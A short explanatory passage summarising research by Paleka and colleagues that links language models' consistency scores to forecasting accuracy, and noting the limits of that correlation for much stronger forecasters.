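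Paleka and colleagues found that language models with better consistency scores also tended to make more accurate forecasts. This is useful because researchers can measure consistency immediately, but may have to wait years to learn whether a forecast was right. Paleka and colleagues also published a set of questions whose answers will be known in 2028. But they could establish the correlation only with questions whose answers became known, and with models not clearly better than the best human forecasters. A much stronger forecaster might be almost perfectly consistent, and its score would then be of little use for judging its accuracy.
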